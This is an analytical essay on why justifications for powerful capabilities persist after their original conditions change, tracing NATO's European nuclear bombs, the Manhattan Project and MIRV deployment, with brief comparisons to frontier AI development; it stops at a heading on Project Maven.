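# Why justifications for keeping powerful capabilities outlive their conditions: nuclear weapons and frontier AI

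## What it means for a justification to outlive its conditions

A justification for a powerful capability is the reason a government or company gives in public for holding it. American officials long said that nuclear weapons in Western Europe made up for the Soviet bloc's larger armies. An AI company may say that it has to build the most capable model because a less careful rival will otherwise build it first. Such reasons depend on facts about technology and politics, but governments and companies often keep the capability after those facts change. In some cases they have reassessed the capability and decided it was still worth having. In others they have found a new reason for it or kept repeating the old one.

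Nuclear weapons offer the longest record of justifications outliving their conditions, yet researchers have written far more about why states acquire the weapons than about how they go on justifying them. The international relations scholar Beaumont (2021), in *Performing Nuclear Weapons*, traces this neglect to the assumption that the weapons are so obviously useful that no sensible government would give them up, so keeping them needs no explanation. Few governments behave as that assumption predicts. Nine states have nuclear weapons, at least 50 have the technical means to build them, and more than 180 live without them. Beaumont treats the nine as the unusual cases and seeks to explain how their governments keep the weapons looking necessary as the world changes.

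Beaumont studies what governments say in public, not their private motives. Any study of justifications has the same limit, since the reason a minister gives may not be the one that persuaded the cabinet. But the stated reason is the one that voters and parliaments can check against the facts.

### Deterrence and frontier AI

Nuclear-armed states most often justify their weapons as a deterrent, meaning that they prevent an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. Let G be what the attacker hopes to gain, C the damage that retaliation would do, and p the attacker's own estimate of the probability of retaliation. The attacker expects a net loss when p × C is greater than G. Nuclear weapons make C so large that a small p can be enough. If the attacker puts the damage at a thousand times the gain, it should hold back whenever p is above one in a thousand. NATO used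 the same reasoning in its 1991 Strategic Concept, where it undertook to convince any aggressor that the risks of starting a war would outweigh the foreseeable gains.

A first strike can lower p by destroying the defender's nuclear forces before the defender can use them. States guard against this with a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, such as missile submarines that an enemy cannot find. Doubt about the defender's will can also lower p. A Soviet leader might have believed that Washington would retaliate for an attack on an American city but doubted that it would do so for a German one. American weapons on European soil raised p by making an American response more likely.

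Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that can write, program and reason across many subjects. A warhead that could destroy a city in 1991 can still do so if it has been maintained, but a model that was at the frontier last year may now be well behind it. Keeping an AI capability therefore requires more than storage. It means continuing to train, hold, run or deploy models at a given level, including unreleased ones. Much of the argument for doing so concerns the lead, the estimated time by which one developer or country is ahead of another in model capability.

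### Condition, purpose and claim

A justification has three parts. The first is a condition, a fact about technology or politics that must hold for the reason to work. The second is a purpose, which is what the holder wants to achieve. The third is a claim that the capability serves that purpose. American nuclear weapons in Europe illustrate all three, because within about a year each part failed for a different group of weapons.

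In its 1988 national security strategy, the White House gave two reasons for the short-range nuclear weapons held by troops, air crews and sailors. They countered the superiority of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, in conventional (non-nuclear) forces, and they linked Europe to the long-range nuclear forces of the United States. The first reason rested on the condition that the Warsaw Pact had the stronger conventional forces. The purpose was to deter or slow an attack by those forces, and the claim was that the short-range weapons would do this.

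In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of most of these weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* (2022) explains why. The condition no longer held because the Warsaw Pact had collapsed, and NATO wrote that year that the threat of a full-scale attack on all its European fronts had effectively ended. The claim for the land-based weapons had also failed. Soviet troops were pulling back eastward, out of range of nuclear artillery and short-range missiles, so those weapons would have been of little use even if the Soviet Union had stayed hostile. At sea, the change had more to do with the purpose, because American ideas about how to fight a war had shifted and the navy had less use for nuclear weapons on its ships.

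The parts of a justification need different kinds of evidence. An analyst can check a condition by counting tanks or reading a treaty. A purpose is a political choice, so facts can make it pointless but cannot refute it. The claim is the hardest to test because deterrence succeeds when nothing happens, and Beaumont argues that it is impossible to prove what a weapon has deterred.

General James Cartwright, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Washington briefing in April 2010 that NATO's nuclear weapons had no military function that other American forces did not already perform. *NATO Clings to Its Cold War Nuclear Relics*, an article from the Arms Control Association, which wanted the bombs removed, paraphrases his remark this way. His point leaves open whether the bombs deter anyone, but it casts doubt on whether they add anything to the deterrence that submarines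 and long-range missiles already provide. For deciding whether to keep the bombs, knowing what they add is more useful than knowing whether they deter anyone.

### Fixed, replaced and renewed justifications

Bush's withdrawal left aircraft bombs as the only US nuclear weapons in Europe. NATO cut their number by about half in 1991, and the unclassified estimate in 2022 was around 100. To sort out what has happened to the reasons for keeping them, it helps to ask whether the holder stated a condition, whether that condition changed, and whether the holder made the decision again based on the new facts.

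A justification is fixed if the holder keeps repeating it after its condition has changed, replaced if the holder gives a new reason for a capability built for another one, and renewed if the holder re-examines the reason on present facts and finds that it still holds. If nobody stated a condition, the test stops at the first question, and the missing condition is itself a finding. Ritchie (2014), in *Response to the Trident Commission Report*, criticized the case for Britain's Trident missile submarines on these grounds, arguing that a reason that does not depend on any particular enemy justifies the weapons permanently.

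NATO handled the bombs fairly well in 1991. The allies had stated a condition, admitted that it had changed, and reviewed the whole force. They gave up nuclear artillery and short-range ground-launched missiles, and kept aircraft bombs as a political and military link between Europe and North America. The White House had already given that link as its second reason in 1988, so nobody invented it to save the bombs, but it had now become the first reason.

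The years after 1991 look more like one justification replacing another. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Cold comfort* (2012) describes how political and psychological reasons, such as reassuring allies, became more important as the military ones weakened, and cites a bipartisan congressional commission that in 2009 treated reassurance as equal in importance to deterrence. A replacement justification can be sound. According to *Deterrence Logic and NATO's Nuclear Posture* (2013), NATO's Central and Eastern European members saw the bombs as indispensable proof that the alliance would defend them, and their confidence has some value. But the new justification depends on these allies needing bombs in Europe to feel safe, with no cheaper alternative that would reassure them, and the people who first deployed the weapons never had to examine that condition.

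NATO's justification for keeping nuclear weapons in Europe barely changed after the Soviet Union ceased to exist. In 1991 the allies described Soviet military strength as the most significant factor in the European balance. They wrote that they would keep "an appropriate mix" of nuclear and conventional forces in Europe for the foreseeable future, because nuclear weapons made the risks of aggression "incalculable and unacceptable". In 1997 they told Russia that they saw no need to change any aspect of their nuclear policy and did not foresee one. In 1999 they repeated the 1991 justification almost exactly.

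Repeated wording does not prove that nobody reconsidered. Also in 1997, NATO's leaders ordered a re-examination of the whole Strategic Concept, and the Congressional Research Service cites reports that the United States quietly removed some of the bombs in the following decade. The allies most likely reviewed the forces and left the reason for keeping them unchanged.

Renewing the justification became possible in 2014, when Russia moved against Ukraine. Hans Kristensen, a nuclear analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, told reporters that the bombs had not deterred Vladimir Putin so far and that the crisis was no reason to keep them. Others, including the former Air Force chief of staff Norton Schwartz, disagreed, according to the Los Angeles Times (2014). Part of the old condition had returned, since a hostile power was using force in Europe. That alone does not renew the justification,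 because Cartwright's doubt applies to a hostile Russia as much as to a friendly one. Officials have since described the purpose more narrowly. According to Defence Industry Europe's *CRS report says U.S. extended nuclear deterrence faces new questions*, American regional nuclear forces exist to deter limited nuclear use and nuclear coercion by Russia, China and North Korea. That purpose differs from stopping an invasion by massed armies, and it needs its own evidence.

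The test would be easier to apply if holders attached an expiry condition, a stated event or finding that would end the justification. NATO came close to doing this in 1991, when it listed the assumptions behind its strategy and promised to review the strategy against them. The main assumptions were that Soviet troops would leave Central and Eastern Europe and that all parties would carry out a new treaty on conventional forces. Because these assumptions were hopeful, the allies would have had grounds to keep more weapons if they failed, and the text did not require anyone to remove the remaining weapons even if the assumptions came true.

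### Path dependence

A capability can also stay because of path dependence, the tendency of early choices to make it harder to change course later. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) explains this tendency through increasing returns, in which each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more attractive compared with the alternatives.

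Pierson gives the example of an urn containing one red ball and one black. Each ball drawn is put back along with another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the second is 2/3, and after two reds it is 3/4. Once the urn holds 100 balls, a single draw shifts the proportions by less than one percentage point. The early draws, which are largely luck, therefore determine the eventual mixture, and nobody can predict it at the outset.

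Pierson takes four sources of increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur, who identified them in competition between technologies. Each could apply to a weapon or an AI programme.

| Source | How it works | A weapon | An AI programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up costs | A large first outlay makes each further unit cheap | Once a state has its laboratories and warhead plants, the next warhead costs little by comparison | A developer with a finished data centre can train the next model without building another |
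| Learning | People get better at what they do repeatedly | Designers and crews build up skill with one system | Engineers learn from each training run how to do the next one better |
| Coordination | An option gains value as others fit themselves to it | Allies equip aircraft and train pilots for a particular bomb | Customers and government offices write their software around a model |
| Adaptive expectations | People back the option they expect to win | Allies who expect the weapon to stay make no other plans | Investors and staff join the developer they expect to lead, which helps it to lead |

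Pierson argues that past investment often keeps producing benefits, so a rival option would need massive new investment before it did better. A government that keeps an old weapon for this reason may be calculating correctly. This differs from the sunk cost fallacy, which is keeping something because it cost a lot, even though money that can't be recovered should not affect the choice.

Pierson argues that the effect is stronger in politics than in markets. A firm with a bad product loses customers, but a defence ministry has no competitor that could put it out of business. Politicians face the drawbacks of a change immediately, while the benefits tend to arrive after they leave office. People who design institutions often make them hard to change in order to bind their successors. And because political results are hard to interpret, people take in the information that fits what they already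 believe and filter out the rest. A justification can become fixed this way without anyone meaning to deceive.

The tendency has limits. Governments can order everyone to switch at once, as the British government did with metric measures, though Pierson thinks this is rare when switching is difficult. The United States began a much larger reversal in 1991. It had kept thousands of short-range nuclear warheads abroad for decades, but by the middle of 1992 it had brought the land-based ones home and removed the naval ones from its ships and submarines.

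### Why persistence does not prove error

A capability that has outlasted its first reason is not necessarily a mistake. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by the economists Liebowitz and Margolis, shows why by separating three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. Only in the third could people have recognised a better option and feasibly taken it.

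Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate their three degrees of path dependence with VHS's victory over Beta in home video recorders. The outcome was first-degree if the formats were equally good, and second-degree if Beta's advantages emerged only later. It was third-degree if buyers had enough information to see that Beta was better and still ended up with VHS, or if everyone would now gain from switching, even after paying the cost, but nobody switched. Liebowitz and Margolis think the first two degrees are common and the third very hard to establish. Pierson replies that the forces that correct bad choices in a market, such as investors who profit by spotting the better long-run option, are much weaker in politics, so avoidable errors should last longer there. Pierson also warns that an institution's survival does not show that it is useful, because the advantage that first favoured it may have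 disappeared long ago.

A justification that never changes shows that the holder has stopped checking it, but the capability may still be worth keeping. To show that keeping it is a mistake, a critic has to name an alternative the holder could have chosen and account for the drawbacks of switching. One drawback is the risk of needing the capability again. That risk depends on the warning time, between the first sign that the capability is needed and the need itself, and the rebuild time, which is how long it would take to recreate the capability. A country that would need ten years to rebuild a weapon and could count on only two years' warning has a reason to keep it through a decade when it isn't needed. That reason weakens as warning time grows or rebuild time shrinks.

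## How weapons acquired new purposes: the atomic bomb and multiple warheads

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, began because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944 its leaders had good evidence that Germany would not, but they carried on, and in August 1945 American aircraft dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. The original justification seems to have been replaced, though whether it was depends on what the leaders wanted from the start. Enough of their minutes and memoranda survive to check this.

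### Fear of a German bomb

In the winter of 1938–39 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons can split uranium nuclei. Physicists soon established that each split releases energy and further neutrons, which makes a chain reaction possible. In August 1939 Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard alerted President Franklin Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb, in a letter that Einstein signed.

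Many of the scientists who joined the American effort had fled Europe and feared a German bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to the project with the British team, thought of the bomb as a deterrent. The condition was that Germany might get the bomb, the purpose was to stop Hitler from using it, and the claim was that he would hold back if the Allies could reply in kind. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the United States expected to have any. He had seen no intelligence on the German work and assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew. The warning also helped his case for a faster programme.

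Germany decided against a full programme that same month. According to the historian Mark Walker, the German army's weapons office had concluded in late 1941 that nuclear research could not influence the outcome of the war, and had handed the work to a civilian body. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* identifies a June 1942 meeting as decisive, when Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, told a military delegation that he was sceptical. Research continued with the backing of Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Walker judges that Germany and the United States had reached similar results by that summer, after which only the Americans built factories.

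The condition had therefore failed before General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, but nobody in Washington knew. If building the bomb was a mistake at that point, no one could have recognised it at the time. It is fairer to judge the leaders by what they did as the facts reached them.

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was not leading to a bomb. Groves replied in January 1944 that he too thought a German bomb unlikely, but that he could not treat this as settled while reports of German uranium stocks remained unexplained. His caution made sense because failing to find a bomb project did not prove that none existed, and a surprise would have been catastrophic. But almost nothing short of occupying Germany could have met his standard, so the German justification for the American bomb was bound to last about as long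 as Germany kept fighting.

Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, changed his justification sooner. In February 1944 he told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with Germany. In June he told some of the same people that it *had been* in a serious race. By then he was using the German threat to explain the project's past spending.

In November 1944 the Alsos mission, the Allied team searching captured laboratories, reached Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, later wrote that the papers there were "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons (quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*). General Leslie Groves held out for further confirmation and accepted only on 23 April 1945 that there no longer seemed to be any possibility of Germany using an atomic bomb in the war (Groves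 1945, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*).

### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat left the project on Christmas Eve 1944. According to *Rotblat Account*, his doubts began that March at a dinner in Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies and losing thousands of soldiers a day against Germany. The scale of the American effort also made Rotblat doubt that Germany could have built a bomb first. When he learned towards the end of the year that the Germans had given up their bomb project, the whole purpose of his being there "ceased to be", and he asked to go home to Britain.

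Rotblat also explains why his colleagues stayed. Most often, they said they were curious whether the calculations were right and thought that any debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat describes all of these as people with a social conscience, but says that most of the scientists were content to let others decide. Ending a project takes a decision, and each of these people had a reason to postpone it or leave it to someone else.

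Secrecy kept the question from spreading. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos presented a file accusing Rotblat of spying. He conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat agreed to say he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

Later retellings simplified the story of Rotblat's departure. *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports the argument of his biographer, Andrew Brown, that he was partly pushed out. Rotblat had refused to take British or American nationality, and Groves was in a dispute with the British over French scientists who wanted to return to Paris. It suited James Chadwick, the head of the British team, to have only Britons on it. Wellerstein thinks Groves's remark about the Soviets is plausible but a little "too perfect". Rotblat also stayed for some eight months after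 hearing it, so the news about Germany probably weighed more. He said in 1996 that he had asked to leave a few days after Chadwick told him of the intelligence report on Germany.

### Money and staff after the German threat

If the German threat had been the only reason for the project, the work should have slowed in the winter of 1944–45. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) reproduces the project's own count of its workforce, which peaked in June 1944 at 125,310 contractor employees. In a comment on that article, the nuclear historian Stan Norris gives monthly spending from the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission. The table lists this spending alongside events relevant to the project's purpose.

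| Month | Event | Spending in the month ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| August 1944 | Spending peaks | 111.4 |
| November 1944 | Alsos finds the Strasbourg papers | 81.8 |
| December 1944 | Rotblat leaves | 74.2 |
| April 1945 | Groves rules out a German bomb | 47.8 |
| May 1945 | Germany surrenders | 69.1 |
| July 1945 | Scientists sign the Szilard petition | 47.2 |
| August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 43.4 |
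| December 1945 | Four months after the bombings | 21.9 |

Spending fell by about 40 per cent between November 1944 and July 1945. Much of the drop came from the shift from building plants to running them after construction peaked in early 1944. From December 1944 to the end of July 1945, when those at the top had little reason left to fear a German bomb, the project still spent about $485 million, more than a quarter of its total up to that point. Spending in 1945 was highest in May, the month Germany surrendered.

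Groves's plans support the same conclusion. He estimated that operations would have cost $485 million in total by June 1945 (the match with the figure above is a coincidence), and he asked for another $697 million for the following twelve months. He promised savings only if the war with Japan ended early. In April 1945 the uranium plants in Tennessee still had about 79,000 construction workers and operators. Employment began to fall steeply in September, after Japan had surrendered.

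### Japan as a target from 1943

Groves told Stimson in the same memorandum that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan." If so, the bomb did not acquire a new purpose, because Germany was never going to be the target.

The best evidence for Groves dates from 5 May 1943, when the outcome of the war was still open and Los Alamos had barely started work. According to its *Minutes of Meetings*, the Military Policy Committee, the small group that supervised the project, discussed where to use the first bomb and leaned towards the Japanese fleet in the harbour at Truk, in the Pacific. One general suggested Tokyo. The others preferred deep water, where a bomb that failed to explode would be hard to salvage. They chose the Japanese over the Germans because they thought the Japanese would be less likely to learn from a recovered bomb.

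In his 1995 article *“Always” the Target?*, the physicist and engineer Arjun Makhijani collects further signs. In the second half of 1943, the head of the project's ordnance group chose the B-29 to carry the bomb, though the Army never meant that aircraft for Europe. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan after mature consideration, and the summary of their meeting does not mention Germany. Makhijani found no plan to use the bomb on Germany, even though the committee thought in August 1943 that one might be ready by the autumn of 1944, when heavy fighting in Europe was certain.

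None of this amounts to a firm decision. Makhijani himself calls the 1943 discussion a blue-sky exercise. The choice of aircraft is weaker evidence than it looks, because Groves kept the British Lancaster bomber as a fallback and the head of the Army Air Forces insisted on an American plane partly out of pride. The committee's reasoning also depended on the German threat, because its members avoided a German target for fear of helping German scientists.

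In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's science adviser, reported to him that successful use of the bomb might determine the outcome of the war, and that it would be extremely serious if the enemy got it first. The report is stronger evidence of why officials wanted the bomb than the targeting record is. It shows that they had two reasons from the beginning, to win the war and to avoid losing the race for the bomb. When the danger of a German bomb no longer applied, they still had the first reason, and they saw the change more as a narrowing of their purpose than a replacement of it.

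For the scientists, a new purpose replaced the old one. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Makhijani that he was amazed by the 1943 discussion and had thought Germany was the first target until it surrendered. Glenn Seaborg, who led the team that first isolated plutonium, had believed the same. Groves kept the scientists out of discussions about using the bomb and encouraged their fear of a German one. When officials state a justification only in secret, and differently to different people, almost nobody can check whether its condition still holds.

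Political pressure had the same effect. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran war mobilization, warned Roosevelt that failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism." Jack Madigan, a War Department official, joked that if the project succeeded Congress would not investigate it, and if it failed Congress would not investigate anything else. Only a working bomb could justify the project's cost, and the officials answerable for the money had an interest in showing that it worked. Makhijani thinks this momentum did more than anything Germany was doing to keep the project going.

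Groves had another reason, which did not depend on the war. He wrote in April 1945 that the country's future would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons, and he listed improving the bomb among the tasks for peacetime.

### The Szilard petition

After Germany surrendered, Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, made the first serious suggestion of not using the bomb, according to what appears to be a passage from Groves's memoir quoted on the blog Isegoria.

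Szilard, who had helped to start the project, organised a petition in July 1945, which seventy scientists signed. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, summarises it. The signatories recalled that the original aim had been defence against the Nazis, asked that the United States use the bomb only after Japan had refused to surrender, and wanted President Truman to make the decision himself. They also warned that if rival powers held such weapons without any control, cities in every country would be in danger of sudden annihilation. In effect, they were asking the government to reconsider whether the bomb was justified on the facts of July 1945.

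By then the government was deciding how to use the bomb. A committee advising Truman had recommended using it as soon as possible and without warning, according to a US Energy Department history on the OSTI website. On 4 July, Britain gave the consent that a wartime agreement required, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945). *Four Days in May* describes the order that followed, which Stimson approved and Truman never signed. The order authorised the first bomb after about 3 August and further bombs as soon as the project had them ready, so the bombing would continue unless someone decided to stop it.

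A defender can say that the leaders still had a reason, since Japan was fighting on and they expected the bomb to shorten the war. Deterrence was not part of the case against Japan, because Groves had reported in April that Japan had no prospect of building a bomb in time. The essay on mistaken races takes the other side, arguing that the project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade. That is a guess about what would have happened if nobody had rushed, and it depends on how soon the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without the great deal it learned from spies in the project.

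### Many warheads on one missile

Twenty years later the American government adopted another nuclear weapon for more than one reason, and this time officials argued about the reasons before Congress.

A long-range ballistic missile carries its warhead above the atmosphere. The warhead then falls to its target inside a re-entry vehicle, a casing that protects it from the heat. Early missiles carried a single warhead, and some later ones carried several that fell around a single target. A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, can send each warhead to a different target. After the main engines stop, the final stage, which carries the warheads, adjusts its course and releases one, then adjusts again and releases the next.

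The best-known argument for MIRV was that it could overcome missile defences. In 1964 the Soviet Union paraded a large interceptor missile in Moscow, and it later built a defence around the city. Such a defence has to hit every incoming warhead, so an attacker can defeat it by sending more warheads than it has interceptors. The United States first planned to confuse the defence with decoys and chaff, strips that reflect radar. But a good enough radar might tell decoys from warheads, whereas extra warheads would be dangerous even if the radar recognised them. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, argued on these grounds for putting MIRVs on two new missiles, the land-based Minuteman III and the submarine-launched Poseidon. The National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control* describes MIRV as in large part a response to the Moscow defences.

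The condition behind that argument largely disappeared on 26 May 1972, when Presidents Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The two countries promised not to build a nationwide missile defence. Each could defend two sites, and a protocol in 1974 cut this to one. They also agreed not to develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States finished one site of its Safeguard system, in North Dakota, and had shut it down by 1975. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) quotes Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, telling Congress in June 1972 that limiting defences "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems."

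The deployment of MIRVs continued anyway. According to the case study *The Origin of MIRV*, the United States fielded its first Minuteman III in 1970, about two years before the presidents signed the treaty, and its first Poseidon in 1971. The Soviet Union followed with land-based missiles in about 1975 and submarine missiles in 1978, after the treaty had removed the best-known reason for having MIRVs.

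The number of American missiles did not change from 1967 to 1975. *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World* (Potter, 1977) lists 1,054 land-based and 656 submarine missiles for each of those years. The United States converted 550 of the land-based missiles to the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads, and *The Origin of MIRV* puts the submarine force at more than 5,000 warheads.

| US missile force | Missiles, before and after MIRV | Targets it could attack before MIRV | Targets it could attack after conversion |
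|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based | 1,054 | 1,054 | about 2,150 |
| Submarine | 656 | 656 | more than 5,000 |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,710 | more than 7,000 |

The force could attack about four times as many targets without adding launchers. Some Soviet missiles carried even more warheads, six on one type and up to ten on another. Counting weapons of all kinds, both arsenals eventually exceeded 10,000 warheads.

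### What officials told the Senate about MIRV

Senate testimony from two officials indicates that the United States had a reason for putting multiple warheads on its missiles (MIRV) that did not depend on missile defences. In testimony on the 1969 defence budget, the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, said that planners in 1961–62 had counted more targets than they had Minuteman missiles. They thought of splitting each missile's payload to cover the extra targets, and later found that this would also work against missile defences. In March 1969 a senator pressed the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, to agree that MIRV was an answer to the missile defence system around Moscow. Laird refused, because Congress had begun paying for MIRV before anyone knew that the system existed.

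The ABM Treaty therefore removed the argument about defences, which was only one of several reasons for MIRV and not the oldest. In internal disputes, McNamara had cited MIRV as proof that missile defence could not work, and used it to resist generals who wanted many more missiles, since MIRVs would cover the additional targets without them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had at first preferred one large warhead per missile, until civilian officials persuaded them otherwise.

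The changes engineers made to the missiles support this account. A warhead needs to be much more accurate to destroy a missile in a concrete silo than to get past a city's defences. In November 1964 officials told the Navy to give Poseidon both MIRVs and better guidance, with hardened military targets as a goal, and very few people outside the programme knew. Laird asked for money to improve Poseidon's accuracy in 1969 but withdrew the request under pressure from the Senate. By mid-1973, a year after the treaty, the new defense secretary, James Schlesinger, had started programmes to make missiles more accurate. Senators could openly debate overwhelming the Moscow defences, but the older reason for MIRVs, destroying more military targets, stayed partly hidden.

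Officials also changed the reasons they stressed. Potter lists four defences of MIRV from these years: a cheap way to cover more targets, a hedge against Soviet missile defences, a tool in the domestic debate over missile defence, and a bargaining chip for negotiations. In 1969 Laird told the Senate that MIRV was not related to the Moscow system, but in a 1985 essay he called it "a needed hedge" against Soviet defences. Both statements can be true, because the first is about why the programme started and the second is about why it was useful. Still, when a programme has four justifications, any one of them can stop applying without anyone having to decide again whether to continue the programme.

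The physicist Richard Garwin, who advised the government on weapons, recalled of MIRVs that once the treaty was signed "we did not really consider giving them up." Officials argued that the Soviets would never accept a ban when the Americans had tested MIRVs and they had not. Satellites and radar could detect test flights, but nobody could tell from outside whether a missile in its silo had one warhead or three. A ban would therefore have been easiest to verify before testing was complete, and harder with each test. An advisory committee told the Nixon administration that monitoring a ban on further tests was feasible.

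Nixon and Kissinger chose not to seek one. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a research institute, argues in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) that they knew the consequences and accepted them. The Soviet Union was building 200 to 300 new missiles a year, and Congress was unwilling to pay for more American ones. Kissinger later called MIRVs "our counterweight to the growing Soviet numbers." He told reporters in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully in 1969 and 1970 about a world full of MIRVs, but Krepon doubts that this regret was sincere.

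Herbert York, a physicist and former Pentagon research chief, thought that so many lines of work led to MIRV that no official decision could have stopped it. *The Origin of MIRV* rejects this, arguing that "technology supplies the means, not the reasons." The Soviet Union's early Venus probes showed that it could release a second vehicle from a spacecraft in orbit, yet it did not develop MIRVs at the time. This evidence suggests that the American government kept MIRV for a reason it had held since about 1962. The weakness in the government's position is that it never reconsidered that reason once missile defence was no longer a justification, although critics had said since 1962 that MIRV would make a first strike more tempting.

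### The arithmetic of a first strike

Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, all in silos, and a warhead destroys the silo it is aimed at with probability 0.7. To be surer, an attacker aims two warheads at each silo. Both fail with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the attacker destroys each silo with probability 0.91.

With one warhead per missile, an attacker with 1,000 missiles can aim two at each of 500 silos and destroy about 455 of them. That leaves the attacker with no missiles and the victim with 545. Aiming one missile at each of the victim's 1,000 silos would destroy more, about 700, but the attacker would still have none left against the 300 that survive.

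With three warheads per missile, aiming two warheads at each of the 1,000 silos takes 2,000 warheads, which 667 missiles can carry. The strike destroys about 910 silos. The attacker keeps 333 missiles with about 1,000 warheads and the victim keeps about 90 missiles with 270 warheads, so striking first now leaves the attacker well ahead.

| | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
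| Missiles fired | 1,000 | 667 |
| Silos destroyed | 455 | 910 |
| Silos destroyed per missile fired | 0.46 | 1.36 |
| Attacker's missiles left | 0 | 333 |
| Victim's missiles left | 545 | 90 |

The key figure is the exchange ratio, the number of silos destroyed per missile fired. It equals 0.455 × *n* when each missile carries *n* warheads and two are aimed at each silo, so it passes 1 once a missile carries three warheads. Better accuracy raises the 0.7 chance that one warhead destroys a silo, and harder silos lower it, but adding warheads raises the ratio either way. Potter traces the argument to a 1962 report by scientists associated with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that worked for the Pentagon.

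A probability of 0.7 is a little high for the period. *The Origin of MIRV* cites a published calculation that gave a 50-kiloton Poseidon warhead about a 62 per cent chance of destroying a typical Soviet silo, assuming it landed within roughly an eighth of a mile. At that figure, two warheads succeed 86 per cent of the time, and the 667 missiles destroy about 856 silos. This estimate also assumes that one warhead's success doesn't affect the other's, but the first explosion can wreck the second warhead as it arrives, which planners recognized only later.

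What each side expects of the other can threaten stability. A government that believes it could lose its missiles within half an hour has a reason to launch them on the first warning, which might be false, or to attack first in a crisis. Its opponent can work this out and has the same reason to hurry, so both can find waiting riskier than launching even if they want peace.

Submarines weaken this conclusion a good deal, because they are hard to find and therefore hard to target. By 1969 nearly 30 per cent of American launchers were at sea, and Potter argues that fear for the land-based missiles was exaggerated, perhaps even irrational. If anything, multiple warheads on submarines helped stability, since more warheads would survive an attack. Schlesinger said in 1974 that even after a more successful Soviet strike than he thought likely, the United States could still kill more than 30 per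 cent of the Soviet population and destroy more than 75 per cent of its industry. The Soviet position was worse. In 1969 less than 15 per cent of its launchers were on submarines, which were also easier for the Americans to track, and about three-quarters were in silos. The American government kept MIRVs partly to offset Soviet numbers, and they posed the greatest threat to the silo-based missiles on which Moscow relied.

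### Taking the extra warheads off

The United States eventually applied the 1962 argument to its own land-based missiles. In 1993 it signed the START II treaty with Russia, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but the treaty never took effect. In June 2002, a day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia said it was no longer bound by START II. The United States retired its ten-warhead land-based missile, the Peacekeeper, in 2005. In a 2010 review of nuclear policy, the Obama administration decided to cut every Minuteman III to one warhead, saying this would reduce the incentive for either side to strike first. The Air Force finished doing so in 2014.

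On the figures used above, an attacker who aims two warheads at a silo holding three expects to destroy 2.73, which is more than it uses. If the silo holds only one, the attacker expects to destroy 0.91. The United States kept multiple warheads on its submarine missiles, where this calculation does not apply, and Russia kept them on some of its land-based missiles.

New START, a separate treaty that took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and let each decide how many to put on a missile. Its expiration in February 2026 removed the last treaty limit on the two largest arsenals. The American reduction was always easy to undo, because some Minuteman IIIs can still carry more than one warhead and the government kept spare warheads in storage. In 2023, a bipartisan commission set up by Congress recommended preparing to put some or all of the stored warheads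 back on missiles and bombers. Its main reason was that the United States would soon face two nuclear rivals of comparable strength, Russia and China, which nobody had in mind when the Air Force first deployed the Minuteman III in 1970.

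## How AI programmes acquired new purposes: Project Maven and the frontier companies

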